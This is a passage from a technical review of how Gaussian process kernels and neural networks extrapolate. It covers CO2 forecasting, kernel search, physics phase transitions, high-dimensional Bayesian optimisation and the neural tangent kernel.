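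A linear term would have helped, but not enough for a longer forecast. Growth was about 2.0 ppm per year at the start of 2002 and 2.7 in mid-2025, so a line fixed at the 2002 rate would have been roughly 9 ppm too low by 2025.

Rasmussen's own later kernel, which Rasmussen (2024), in *Mauna Loa Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Model*, documents, no longer uses a Gaussian kernel for the trend. The prior mean is 280 ppm, the concentration before industrialisation. The trend starts from zero in 1750 and is a sum of random walks of different smoothness: Brownian motion, which is white noise integrated once, and white noise integrated two and three times. Maximising the marginal likelihood set the size of the twice-integrated term to zero. With the earlier measurement fixed at t′ and t beyond it, the thrice-integrated kernel is

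t′⁵/20 + (t − t′)t′⁴/8 + (t − t′)²t′³/12

which is a parabola in t. Past the last measurement, Brownian motion contributes a constant, so the forecast for the trend is exactly a parabola and never returns to 280.

In July 2025 Rasmussen forecast that the CO2 concentration would reach 450 ppm by October 2033, give or take 17 months. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports that the monthly average for May 2026 was 432.3 ppm by the official US measurement, 1.8 ppm more than a year before. That increase is less than the estimated growth rate of 2.7 ppm per year. But the Brownian term has a standard deviation of 0.51 ppm over one year, so one slow year is compatible with the model, and a comparison in 2033 will be more informative.

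In *Measuring the robustness of Gaussian processes to kernel choice*, Stephenson, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) examine how much such forecasts depend on the exact kernel. They point out that infinitely many kernels fit a qualitative description such as "smooth and stationary", while analysts pick from a handful of convenient ones. Their method searches for a different kernel that fits the same description but changes the conclusion. They found such a kernel in some applications, including predicting future carbon dioxide levels.

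### Automatic search and spectral mixtures

Rasmussen and Williams chose their components by looking at a plot. In 2013 Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues automated this step. Their search scores four base kernels (Gaussian, periodic, linear and rational quadratic) and picks the best. It then tries adding each base kernel to the chosen one, multiplying the chosen one by each, and replacing it with each of the others. If the chosen kernel is Gaussian, this gives eleven candidates. The search keeps the best candidate, repeats the process on each part of the new kernel expression, and stops when the score no longer improves or the expression reaches a set size.

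The score is the maximised log marginal likelihood minus (p/2) log n, where p is the number of fitted parameters. An extra parameter therefore raises the score only if it makes the data more than √n times as probable, which is about 23 times for a record of 520 months.

This method can find a periodic or linear component that nobody specified in advance, and the forecast then continues the pattern. But the search ranks candidates by the same one-step predictions as before. When two expressions predict equally well, such as a linear kernel and a Gaussian kernel with a very long length-scale, the penalty favours the one with fewer parameters. In that case, a preference for short formulas, built from base kernels that somebody chose, determines whether the forecast rises forever or eventually turns back.

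Wilson and Adams, also in 2013, replaced the list of base kernels with a flexible spectral density, which they model as a mixture of bell curves. A bell curve centred on frequency μ with standard deviation s, together with its mirror image at −μ, gives the kernel exp(−s²τ²/2) cos(μτ), so a mixture with weights w gives

k(τ) = Σ_q w_q exp(−s_q²τ²/2) cos(μ_q τ)

Each term is a wave under a Gaussian envelope with length-scale 1/s, so the narrower a component's bell curve, the farther its wave continues into the forecast. If a component has a frequency of one cycle per year and a spread of 0.01 cycles per year, its length-scale is 1/(2π · 0.01), or about 16 years. A few length-scales past the data, the forecast is back at the prior mean. If the spread is zero, the component is a pure cosine, which never fades.

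The spread is also what a short record determines least well. Over a 40-year record, a wave whose envelope has a length-scale of 400 years looks almost the same as a wave that lasts forever, so the marginal likelihood hardly differs between them. This is why the seasonal decay times in the table range from 90 to 180 years.

Evenly spaced inputs create a second ambiguity. The kernel exp(−τ²/2) cos(2πτ) equals the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 whenever τ is a whole number. For training inputs 0, 1 and 2, the two kernels therefore give the same matrix K and the same marginal likelihood, whatever the outputs are. Yet at x = 1.5 one predicts 1.66 and the other −1.66, so the ambiguity affects even interpolation.

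Spectral mixtures have had mixed results in practice. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Ament and colleagues, 2026) ranks 16 methods by the accuracy of their probability forecasts on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting datasets. A Gaussian process with a four-component spectral mixture had an average rank of 10.9, where 1 is best. One with a Gaussian kernel ranked 12.4, and repeating the previous season ranked 9.7.

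### Settings that work only near the data

*Implications of Gaussian Process Kernel Mismatch for Out-of-Distribution Data* (Coker and Doshi-Velez, 2023) finds that when the kernel does not match the true function, fitting its settings usually gives the best results on test points drawn from the same distribution as the training data, but can give poor results on points from elsewhere. Maximising the marginal likelihood selects the length-scale that best predicts the next nearby point, and that length-scale also determines where predictions return to the mean.

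They tried three remedies and found some evidence for two of them. One of the two learns the smoothness of the function from the data with a discrete cosine transform, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies. The other replaces the Gaussian process with a Student-t process, which gives more probability to extreme functions. Its posterior mean has the same formula as before, so for a given kernel the forecast doesn't change, but the posterior variance is multiplied by

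(ν + yᵀK⁻¹y − 2) / (ν + n − 2)

where ν > 2 sets how heavy the tails are. The stated uncertainty now depends on the outputs, which is never true of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. For the three points with ℓ = 1 and ν = 5 the factor is 1.18. If the outputs were ten times as large, it would be 69, and the error bars would be about eight times as wide.

Deep kernel learning, in which a neural network transforms the inputs before an ordinary kernel compares them, was the remedy without supporting evidence. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021) offers a likely reason. Maximising the marginal likelihood over a network's thousands of parameters can overfit badly, whereas a standard kernel has only a handful, which do little more than adjust the degree of smoothing. A more flexible kernel can fit the training data in more ways, and each fit behaves differently away from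 the data.

### Predicting a phase from measurements of another

The most encouraging evidence for choosing a kernel from the training data alone comes from physics. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained models on one side of a phase transition and tested them on the other. They built on a 2018 study by Vargas-Hernández and colleagues, which showed that Gaussian processes could extrapolate across a transition in some cases.

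The task sounds impossible, because a material changes character abruptly at a transition. A magnet above its critical temperature T_c has no magnetisation, and below T_c it has some. But the abrupt change is in a derived quantity. The underlying free energy, as a function of temperature T and magnetisation m, changes smoothly, and in the simplest textbook form it is

f(T, m) = a(T − T_c)m² + bm⁴

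with a and b positive. Above T_c this curve has one minimum, at m = 0. Below T_c the first coefficient is negative and there are two minima, where m² = a(T_c − T)/2b. A model that has learned from the hot side how the coefficient of m² falls with temperature needs only to continue the fall, and the two minima appear. The outcome would be different if the model had learned the magnetisation itself. Every training output above T_c would then be zero, and any zero-mean kernel would predict zero below it too.

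Wei and colleagues used five systems:

- the free energy of a ferromagnet (the Heisenberg model)
- the free energy of a mixture of two substances that separate when cooled (Flory–Huggins)
- the energy of an electron moving through a crystal that it distorts (a polaron), where the momentum with the lowest energy shifts away from zero once the coupling to the crystal is strong enough
- the average temperature profile in a layer of fluid heated from below, which starts to circulate when the heating is strong enough (Rayleigh–Bénard convection)
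- laboratory measurements of the energies of electrons that light ejects from a copper-oxide superconductor (ARPES), where a gap in the spectrum closes as the temperature rises

The first two have exact formulas, the next two come from numerical simulation, and only the ARPES data are experimental and noisy.

They fitted each model to 80% of the points sampled on the training side, used the rest for validation, and chose all settings without any data from the other side. The models were ridge regression on polynomials, ridge regression on random Fourier features, a Gaussian process whose kernel came from the kind of search described above, and several neural networks. The table shows the squared error on the unseen side divided by the variance of the true values there, so a model that always predicted the true average would score 1. The number in brackets is the percentage error in the location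 of the transition.

| System | Polynomial | Random Fourier features | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferromagnet | 0.048 (4.7) | 0.028 (1.6) | 0.033 (1.3) | 0.20 (15.7) |
| Mixture | 0.0014 (3.7) | 0.00075 (2.6) | 0.00000009 (0.4) | 0.32 (34.2) |
| Polaron | 0.0033 (0.7) | 0.0037 (0.4) | 0.0016 (0.9) | 0.30 (14.9) |
| ARPES | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.0083 | 0.11 |
| Heated fluid | 0.032 (5.0) | 0.092 (2.9) | 0.052 (2.1) | 0.018 (10.8) |

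On four of the systems, the polynomial and kernel methods did far better than the neural network, a standard multi-layer perceptron. The network fitted the training side to numerical precision but missed the two minima entirely. Four other architectures also failed, including one with the physical equations in its training objective. These failures come from how networks extrapolate, which a later section covers.

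On the heated fluid, the network had the lowest error of any method. The test region was the side without circulation, where the temperature falls linearly with height and doesn't depend on the strength of the heating. The network's tanh units saturate outside the data, so its prediction also became almost independent of the heating. This matched the true behavior by coincidence, much as a kernel that returns to a constant does well on a flat function. The network was still worse than the other methods at finding where circulation begins, with an error of 10.8% against 5.0% or less.

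### A bound on the error without measurements

Wei and colleagues also ask how large the error on the extrapolation region Q could be before anyone has measured there. They define the transfer coefficient as the mean squared error on Q divided by the mean squared error on the training region P. If the coefficient has a known upper limit, multiplying that limit by the validation error on P gives an upper bound on the error on Q.

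Suppose the difference between the true function and the fitted one is a weighted sum of N known features, g(x) = wᵀφ(x). The mean square of g is wᵀBw over P and wᵀAw over Q, where B and A are the averages of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over P and Q respectively. The largest possible ratio wᵀAw / wᵀBw is the largest λ that solves the generalised eigenvalue problem Av = λBv. Computing this ratio requires the positions of the inputs but no outputs from either region.

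A one-dimensional example shows how much the features matter. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 2] and the new inputs over [4, 6]. If the prediction error is a constant, the mean squared error is the same on both sets. If the error can be any straight line, the mean squared error on the new inputs can be up to about 50 times that on the training inputs, and if it can be any parabola, up to about 3,170 times.

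In the experiments, the bound exceeded the measured coefficient by a roughly constant factor at every training-set size. Two older bounds for polynomials, which use only the volumes of the regions, were many orders of magnitude higher. The Gaussian process's error bars had the right shape but were too small, consistent with the overconfidence that Karvonen and Oates describe for the Gaussian kernel.

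When Wei and colleagues moved the training region farther from the transition, the measured coefficient and the bound grew roughly as a power of the distance. This is expected for polynomials, since a parabola's square grows as the fourth power. For random Fourier features, they prove two limits, one that grows as a power of the distance, with an exponent set by the number of frequencies, and one that doesn't depend on distance. The second exists because each wave has the same size everywhere, so a sum of waves can be small on P and large on Q only if the waves cancel on P, and the frequencies and the width of P limit how much they can cancel. The measured coefficient levelled off in the polaron data and barely grew for the heated fluid. The observed exponents are much smaller than the theorem's, and the theorem doesn't predict where the levelling off begins.

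The guarantee depends on the error being a combination of the chosen features, a condition that only the ferromagnet meets exactly. In the other four cases, Wei and colleagues justify it by the smoothness of the quantity, and the bound still held. The ratio is infinite for the full function space of a kernel such as the Gaussian, because that space contains functions that are tiny on P and large on Q. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the Gaussian process, and the random features are only a stand-in for it.

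The computation also weakens the guarantee slightly. B is nearly singular, so the code adds a small constant ε to its diagonal. This can only lower the computed eigenvalue, and the effect is largest for functions that almost vanish on P and grow outside it. Two models that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere differ by such a function. The computed eigenvalue therefore bounds the error on Q in terms of the error on P plus ε|w|², so the guarantee also requires an assumption about the size of the unknown w.

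All five transitions are continuous. At a discontinuous transition, the data on the measured side may give a model much less to extrapolate from, and Wei and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

### Learning the prior from other datasets

Someone who has many similar curves can learn the kernel from them. Lin and colleagues, at Meta, take S earlier curves f₁, …, f_S and use their average m(x) as the prior mean. The kernel is the average product of their deviations from it:

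k(x, x′) = (1/S) Σₛ (fₛ(x) − m(x)) (fₛ(x′) − m(x′))

With one input fixed, this kernel is a weighted sum of the earlier curves' deviations from their average, so a prediction is the average curve plus a combination of those deviations. If all the earlier curves were multiples of x, the three example points give a forecast of 10 at x = 10. If the earlier curves were multiples of a line that goes flat after x = 2, the same three points give a forecast of 2.

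The earlier curves must extend beyond the point where the new one stops. Lin and colleagues tested this on neural network learning curves, which record accuracy over 50 rounds of training, for 2,000 configurations on each of 35 tasks. Forecasting the end of a run from its beginning is extrapolation for that run, but other runs show how such curves end. The learned prior was more accurate than fitted power laws and than a neural network pre-trained for such forecasts, especially when only a small part of the curve was available.

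With a single series there are no other curves, so they cut it into overlapping windows and treated these as separate examples. For Mauna Loa they used windows from 1975 to 2010 and forecast the years after. Their error was 21.5% lower than with Rasmussen's hand-built kernel. On GIFT-Eval the method had an average rank of 7.6, the best of the eight statistical methods, though the neural network PatchTST averaged 3.1.

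Cutting one series into windows works only if the future resembles earlier stretches of the past, and the learned kernel can forecast no further ahead than the windows extend. Beyond that range, Lin and colleagues make the model return to an ordinary base kernel such as the Matérn. Without this step, interpolating the learned kernel made the variance collapse there and produced very confident predictions where there was no data.

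### Knowledge from outside the training data

Every successful forecast in this section used information beyond its own training outputs. Rasmussen and Williams fixed the seasonal period at one year, and Rasmussen later supplied the pre-industrial level and the year 1750. Wei and colleagues relied on physicists to pick a quantity that stays smooth through the transition, and on the theory that such quantities are nearly low-degree polynomials. Lin and colleagues used other curves, or assumed that one curve repeats its own history.

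Within those limits, the training data determined the coefficients, showed which component Rasmussen didn't need, and, in the physics experiments, were enough to select among kernels with the right smoothness. But they cannot show the effect of a cause that has not acted yet. Rasmussen's date of October 2033 depends on countries taking no drastic action to cut emissions, and Mauna Loa data up to 2025 cannot show whether they will take such action.

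## Does the same picture hold in many dimensions?

So far the inputs have mostly been single numbers, and points far from the data were unusual. In practical problems, each input often consists of hundreds of numbers. Distances behave differently in that many dimensions, and a Gaussian kernel can treat almost every new point as far from the data.

### Distances in a hundred dimensions

The squared distance between two points drawn independently from the standard normal distribution in d dimensions has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). In one dimension, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so some pairs nearly coincide and others lie far apart. In 100 dimensions, the mean is 200 and the standard deviation is 28, so the distance itself is about 14, give or take 1. The typical distance keeps growing with d but its spread stays near 1, an effect known as the concentration of distances.

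With ℓ = 1, the Gaussian kernel gives such a pair a similarity of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. More data barely helps. Among a thousand training points, the one nearest to a new point is typically at a squared distance of about 130, which gives a similarity of only e⁻⁶⁵. The kernel matrix is then the identity to within floating-point precision, so the model reproduces the training outputs and predicts its prior mean practically everywhere else. In one dimension, predictions returned to a constant in gaps or beyond the data, but here they do so even at new points from the same distribution as the training points.

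With ℓ = 10, the typical similarity is e⁻¹, or 0.37. About two thirds of all pairs have a similarity between 0.32 and 0.42, and about 95% between 0.28 and 0.49. Every training point now has some influence on the prediction, but they all have nearly the same similarity to the new point. The model can learn the function's shape only from the small differences between those similarities.

### The Gaussian kernel becomes nearly linear

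Multiplying out the squared distance splits the Gaussian kernel into three factors:

exp(−|x − x′|²/2ℓ²) = exp(−|x|²/2ℓ²) · exp(−|x′|²/2ℓ²) · exp(x·x′/ℓ²)

Let ℓ² grow in proportion to the dimension, and take ℓ² = d for simplicity. The squared length |x|² is close to d, so the factors that contain only |x|² or |x′|² are both close to e^(−1/2). In 100 dimensions they vary by about 7% from point to point. The quantity x·x′/d averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.1 here. The exponential of such a small number is close to the first few terms of its series, so for two different points

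k(x, x′) ≈ e⁻¹ · (1 + x·x′/d + (x·x′)²/2d² + …)

This is a constant kernel plus a linear kernel plus corrections. Inside the brackets, the constant term is 1, the linear term is typically about 0.1 and the quadratic term about 0.005.

For a point paired with itself, x·x/d is about 1, and the terms of the series are 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6 and so on. A random function from this prior therefore isn't nearly linear. The constant and linear parts each hold 37% of its variance, and the curved parts hold the other 26%. But the curved parts at two different points are almost uncorrelated, so measuring the function at one point says almost nothing about its curvature elsewhere. They show up in the kernel matrix almost only on the diagonal:

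K ≈ e⁻¹ · (11ᵀ + XXᵀ/d) + 0.26 I

where 1 is a column of ones and the rows of X are the training inputs. The term 0.26 I has exactly the form of a noise variance. Even with noise-free data, then, the Gaussian kernel predicts much like ridge regression on a straight-line model, with a penalty that nobody chose. Noureddine El Karoui proved a general version of this in 2010, for n and d growing in proportion. His result for distance-based kernels includes further terms for the variation in the lengths of the inputs.

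Suppose the true function is the first coordinate, x₁, and we train the model on its exact values in 100 dimensions with ℓ = 10. With 100 training points, the predicted slope along x₁ is about 0.4, because the implicit noise variance shrinks it. With 1,000 points, the slope is about 0.9, and the prediction is roughly 0.9 · x₁ · exp(−x₁²/200), the same shape that long length-scales gave in one dimension. Since x₁ rarely exceeds 3, the prediction is almost linear in x₁ for new points from the same distribution. At x₁ = 30, it has fallen back to about 0.3.

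Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, describe the kernel matrix of a distance-based kernel in high dimensions as asymptotically rank one once the diagonal is removed, which would leave only the constant. This describes the largest part of the matrix fairly well, but the model learns about x₁ through the much smaller linear part. They also show that a full-rank kernel matrix, such as K with its 0.26 I term, can reproduce any training outputs almost perfectly, so a small training error is weak evidence of a small error on new points.

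### What a rotationally invariant kernel can learn

More data should eventually reveal the curvature. How much more is the subject of Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*. They consider kernels whose value stays the same when both inputs rotate together. The Gaussian and Matérn-1/2 kernels have this property, and so does the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth. In their analysis the dimension grows with the sample, as d ≈ n^β for some β > 0. (For inputs with unequal variances, d is an effective dimension, the sum of the variances along the principal directions divided by the largest.)

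Their theorem covers length-scales with ℓ² proportional to d. As n grows, the kernel ridge prediction, averaged over the noise, converges to a polynomial of degree at most 2⌊2/β⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the inputs lie on a sphere, the degree is at most ⌊2/β⌋. The error on new points therefore can't fall below that of the best such polynomial for any ridge parameter, even without noise.

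The proof follows the expansion above. As d grows, x·xᵢ/d shrinks for every training point xᵢ, so each slice k(x, xᵢ) of the kernel becomes a low-degree polynomial in x, with an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. The prediction is a weighted sum of these n slices. The weights stay bounded on average because the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above zero, much as the term 0.26 I suggests. The weighted sum of the n errors therefore vanishes as d grows.

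With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, β is 1/2, and the theorem allows polynomials of degree up to 8, or 4 on the sphere. Ghorbani and colleagues had earlier proved a stricter limit of ⌊1/β⌋ in a narrower setting, which gives degree 2 here. Counting coefficients also supports degree 2, because 100 inputs have 5,050 products of two inputs, fewer than the 10,000 points, but 171,700 products of three. Donhauser and colleagues accept that their limit isn't the tightest possible, since they aimed to show that the barrier exists for many kernels and input distributions.

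In simulations with 4,000 noise-free points and a cubic target, 2x₁³, the kernel method did no better than the best linear fit when the dimension was high. As the dimension fell, the error dropped to the level of the linear fit, stayed there over a range of dimensions, and then went to zero. In another test, with 100 exact values of sin(2πx₁), adding irrelevant inputs flattened the fitted wave into a straight line.

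Changing the length-scale doesn't remove the barrier. If ℓ² grows more slowly than d, the prediction tends to zero almost everywhere, as with ℓ = 1 above. For Matérn-1/2, the barrier provably remains even in the flat limit.

Breaking the symmetry between inputs does help. On a dataset of 372 residential buildings with 107 features, they added features one at a time, choosing the most useful first. The prediction error fell and then rose again. They attribute the rise to the polynomial barrier rather than to noise, because ridge regression and exact interpolation had nearly the same error. For images, kernels with a convolutional structure break the symmetry by treating nearby pixels differently from distant ones. They argue that the good performance of plain Gaussian kernels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, only suggests that a linear or polynomial fit would work as well.

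### Length-scales in Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation has tested these kernels in practice. The method looks for the best value of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. It fits a Gaussian process to the evaluations so far, uses the prediction and its standard deviation to choose the next point to evaluate, and repeats. For years many practitioners believed that it failed beyond about 20 input dimensions.

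Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, attribute the difficulty in many dimensions to length-scales that are too short. Inputs usually lie between 0 and 1, where the squared distance between two random points averages d/6. In 24 dimensions with ℓ = 0.5, the typical similarity is e⁻⁸, and they find that the kernel matrix stays close to the identity even with 5,000 points. They propose a prior distribution for the length-scales that shifts upwards in proportion to √d. At the prior's most likely length-scale, two random points have a similarity of about 0.14 in any dimension. They tested this on five tasks, from a car design problem with 124 inputs to the control of a simulated humanoid with 6,392. Compared with methods designed for high dimensions, theirs was the best on three tasks and among the top two on the others.

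Training can also fail for a numerical reason. Software usually fits ℓ by following the gradient of the marginal likelihood from a starting value. With 200 inputs and ℓ = 0.5, the typical similarity is about e⁻⁶⁷, so a small change in ℓ has no effect the computer can detect, and ℓ stays where it started. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, trained on 500 points from two test functions. With the Gaussian kernel, training failed from 200 inputs upwards when ℓ started at 0.5, and from 400 when it started at 1. With Matérn-5/2, whose similarity decays more slowly, training did not fail until 400 inputs when ℓ started at 0.5, and never failed when it started at 1. Starting at ℓ = √d prevented the failure for both kernels, up to the 600 inputs they tried.

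Good optimisation results don't prove that the model predicts well, though. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, attribute success at around 1,000 inputs to local search. Many programs propose new points by changing about 20 coordinates of the best point so far, which makes progress even if the model is uninformative everywhere else. They also found that two standard benchmarks are easier than their size suggests. Only about 31 of the 124 inputs in the car design problem needed careful tuning, and about 69 of 180 did in Lasso-DNA, a gene-data problem. The best solutions mostly put the other inputs at the edge of their range.

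### Plain linear kernels

If a Gaussian kernel in high dimensions learns little more than a linear function, a linear kernel might do as well. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, using 1,000 evaluations on tasks with 60 to 6,392 inputs. The plain linear kernel often failed. A linear function has no peak inside the search region, so the search always chose points on the boundary, and on two tasks it chose only corners. They then mapped the inputs onto a sphere before applying the linear kernel. This mapping barely changes most points in high dimensions, but with it the linear kernel matched the best existing methods. Polynomial kernels of up to degree 5 on the same sphere did almost no better.

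Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization*. They tested 17 methods on five tasks, also with 1,000 evaluations. The table gives the best value found, averaged over four runs.

| Task (inputs) | Better is | Gaussian | Linear on a sphere | Plain linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover path planning (100) | higher | 3.55 | 4.10 | 3.95 |
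| Car design (124) | lower | 217.8 | 246.8 | 274.7 |
| Lasso-DNA (180) | lower | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.312 |
| Tuning a support vector machine (388) | lower | 0.061 | 0.112 | 0.226 |
| Simulated humanoid (6,392) | higher | 503 | 638 | 435 |
| Average rank among 17 methods | lower | 6.6 | 8.2 | 13.0 |

The spherical linear kernel clearly loses on the car and support vector machine tasks and wins on the humanoid. The rover results vary too much between runs to draw firm conclusions from. Yun and colleagues chose points in batches of 20, which may explain some of the disagreement with Doumont and colleagues. Their method, in which a language model proposes new kernels during the search, had an average rank of 1.2.

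The linear kernel's success also depends on how the training points are chosen. When Doumont and colleagues trained models on 400 points spread evenly over the search region and tested them on 100 more, the Gaussian kernel usually predicted better than either linear kernel. When they trained on the first 400 points of an optimisation run and predicted the next 100, all three did about equally well. They suggest that this is because the search picks points close together, and even a complicated function is almost linear over a small region. The theorem on polynomials doesn't cover such runs, because it assumes the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

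### One length-scale or hundreds?

Most of these programs fit a separate length-scale for every input to learn which inputs matter. With little data, the marginal likelihood can't determine them. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, point out that the kernel matrix depends on the length-scales only through the n(n − 1)/2 scaled distances between training points. Ten points have 45 such distances, so with more than 45 inputs, some changes to the length-scales leave the marginal likelihood exactly the same but alter the predictions at new points.

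They replaced the separate length-scales with a single shared one and changed nothing else. On 100-dimensional random functions whose true length-scales differed between inputs, the method usually still found better values with the shared length-scale. Of six applied tasks with 100 to 6,392 inputs, the shared length-scale helped most clearly on three, while results on the support vector machine task somewhat favored separate ones. Separate length-scales did better when the true ones could differ by a factor of up to 199.

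This seems to contradict the advice of Donhauser and colleagues to break the symmetry between inputs. Both can be right, because learning which inputs matter uses up data, and a few hundred evaluations may be too few to make that worthwhile. Someone who already knows which inputs matter can leave out the rest without using data to identify them.

### Is every new point an extrapolation?

By a common definition, a prediction is extrapolation if the new input lies outside the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights. In 2021, Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that prediction in more than about 100 dimensions is almost always extrapolation in this sense.

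If the inputs are standard normal in 100 dimensions, a new point x has length about 10, and the training points' components in the direction of x follow a standard normal distribution. If x lies inside the hull, it is a weighted average of training points, so at least one of these components must reach about 10. The probability that a given training point's component does so is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Even with a trillion training points, the chance that x lies inside the hull is at most about one in a hundred billion.

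But whether a point is inside the hull is a poor guide to the error there. In the earlier example with 1,000 exact values of x₁, practically every new point is outside the hull. With ℓ = 10, the typical error is about 0.1, while x₁ has a standard deviation of 1. With ℓ = 1 and the same training inputs, the model predicts zero and the typical error is 1. Predictions can also be poor inside the hull, as they were in the gaps between the three example points when ℓ was 0.1.

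Even if real data usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension, the convex hull definition can still misclassify interpolation as extrapolation. Suppose we record the temperature at a thousand times of day and represent each time as a point on a circle, like the tip of a clock hand. The hull of those points is a polygon inside the circle, so every new time of day lies outside it, even one a few seconds from two measurements. Yet predicting the temperature at that moment is ordinary interpolation. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun themselves concluded that the definition is a poor guide to how well a model generalises.

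Lying outside the hull also doesn't distinguish typical new points from remote ones. In 100 dimensions, a typical new point and the same point multiplied by four both lie outside the hull. With ℓ = 10, the model predicts x₁ to within about 0.1 at the original point. At the enlarged point, the Gaussian factor exp(−|x|²/2ℓ²) is about 1,800 times smaller, and the prediction is almost exactly the prior mean.

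## How do neural networks extrapolate, seen as kernel machines?

Anyone who uses a Gaussian process has to pick a kernel. A neural network already has one, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which follows from the network's design and the current values of its parameters. Write f(x; θ) for the network's output at input x, where θ stands for all the parameters. The kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients at two inputs:

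k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

The gradient of a network's output at an input lists how strongly that output responds to a small change in each parameter. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, x and x′, so it is large when the parameter changes that raise the output at x also raise it at x′. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced this kernel in 2018 and showed that a very wide network trains as if it were doing regression with it.

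### Why a very wide network does kernel regression

Suppose gradient descent with very small steps reduces the squared error ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Each parameter moves against its gradient, and the chain rule gives the resulting change in the output at any input x, including inputs far from the data:

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

An error at a training point xᵢ thus changes the prediction at x in proportion to the kernel between the two. This equation holds for a network of any width, but k usually changes along with the parameters.

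If k stays constant, the equation has a simple solution. The errors at the training points shrink exponentially to zero, fastest along the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix K with the largest eigenvalues. Once they have vanished, the prediction, averaged over the random starting values of the parameters, is

f(x) = kₓᵀK⁻¹y

This is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with noise-free data. A single trained network's prediction also includes part of the random function the network computed before training, which averages out over many random initializations.

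Great width keeps k constant. A network with one hidden layer of m units computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x̂)

where σ is the activation function and x̂ is the input with a 1 appended, which gives every unit a bias term. A unit change in one parameter alters the output by only about 1/√m. But if every parameter moves by about 1/√m in the helpful direction, the m small effects add up to about 1. With 10,000 units, each parameter needs to move by only about 0.01, so the gradients hardly change. The kernel is also an average over m random units, so it approaches a fixed value as m grows. In their review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe this as the "lazy" regime.

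### The activation function sets the growth

The most common activation function is ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). For one-dimensional inputs, its kernel works out to

k(x, x′) = (1 + x x′)(1 − φ/π) + |x − x′|/2π

where φ = |arctan x − arctan x′| is the angle between x̂ and x̂′. Hold x′ fixed and let x grow. The angle settles at a constant, and everything else grows in proportion to x, so each slice of the kernel becomes a straight line. A weighted sum of slices becomes a straight line too.

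Adding layers doesn't change this, because doubling the input of a ReLU unit doubles its output when the input is positive and leaves it at zero otherwise. If σ(z) = z² instead, one hidden layer gives a quadratic, and each additional layer doubles the degree.

By contrast, saturating activations such as tanh have outputs between −1 and 1, and their derivative is close to zero unless the unit's input is near zero. At a distant x, the fraction of units that still respond to changes in their weights is roughly proportional to 1/x. This factor cancels the growth of x x′, so the slice levels off. The table shows this for the example points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), using erf, an S-shaped function much like tanh whose kernel has an exact formula.

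| x | The line y = x | ReLU kernel | erf kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −1.88 | −1.59 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.84 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.68 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.51 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.68 | 2.08 |

The erf prediction eventually settles at 1.83, which is neither the prior mean nor the average of the data. A network that levels off like this can't continue a trend, which is consistent with Wei and colleagues' tanh network failing to find the two minima of the free energy.

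### A straight line in every direction

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gave the first precise result of this kind, for a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. Along a ray from the origin, the slope of the network's prediction f(tv), where v is a direction and t the distance, approaches a constant β_v that depends on v and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β_v at a distance of order 1/ε.

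The rate depends on where the hidden units switch on or off. In one dimension, a unit with weight w and bias b has its kink at x = −b/w. If w and b are independent standard Gaussians, the kink lies beyond a distance t to the right with probability arctan(1/t)/π, which is about 1/(πt) for large t. About 15% of the units have their kink beyond x = 2 but only about 3% have it beyond x = 10, so fewer kinks remain to bend the prediction as x grows. In the example, the ReLU prediction rises by 0.843 from x = 2 to x = 3 and by 0.834 from x = 4 to x = 5, approaching the limiting slope of 0.832.

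A finite ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so along any straight line it must eventually become linear. Xu and colleagues point out that this alone does not determine where the last piece begins or its slope. To see where it begins in practice, they trained networks with over 2,000 combinations of target function, training range and network settings, using 2 or 4 layers and 64 to 512 units per layer. They then fitted straight lines to each network's predictions along 5,000 random directions, out to a distance of ten times the training range. R² was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases, so most of these networks became linear almost as soon as they left the data.

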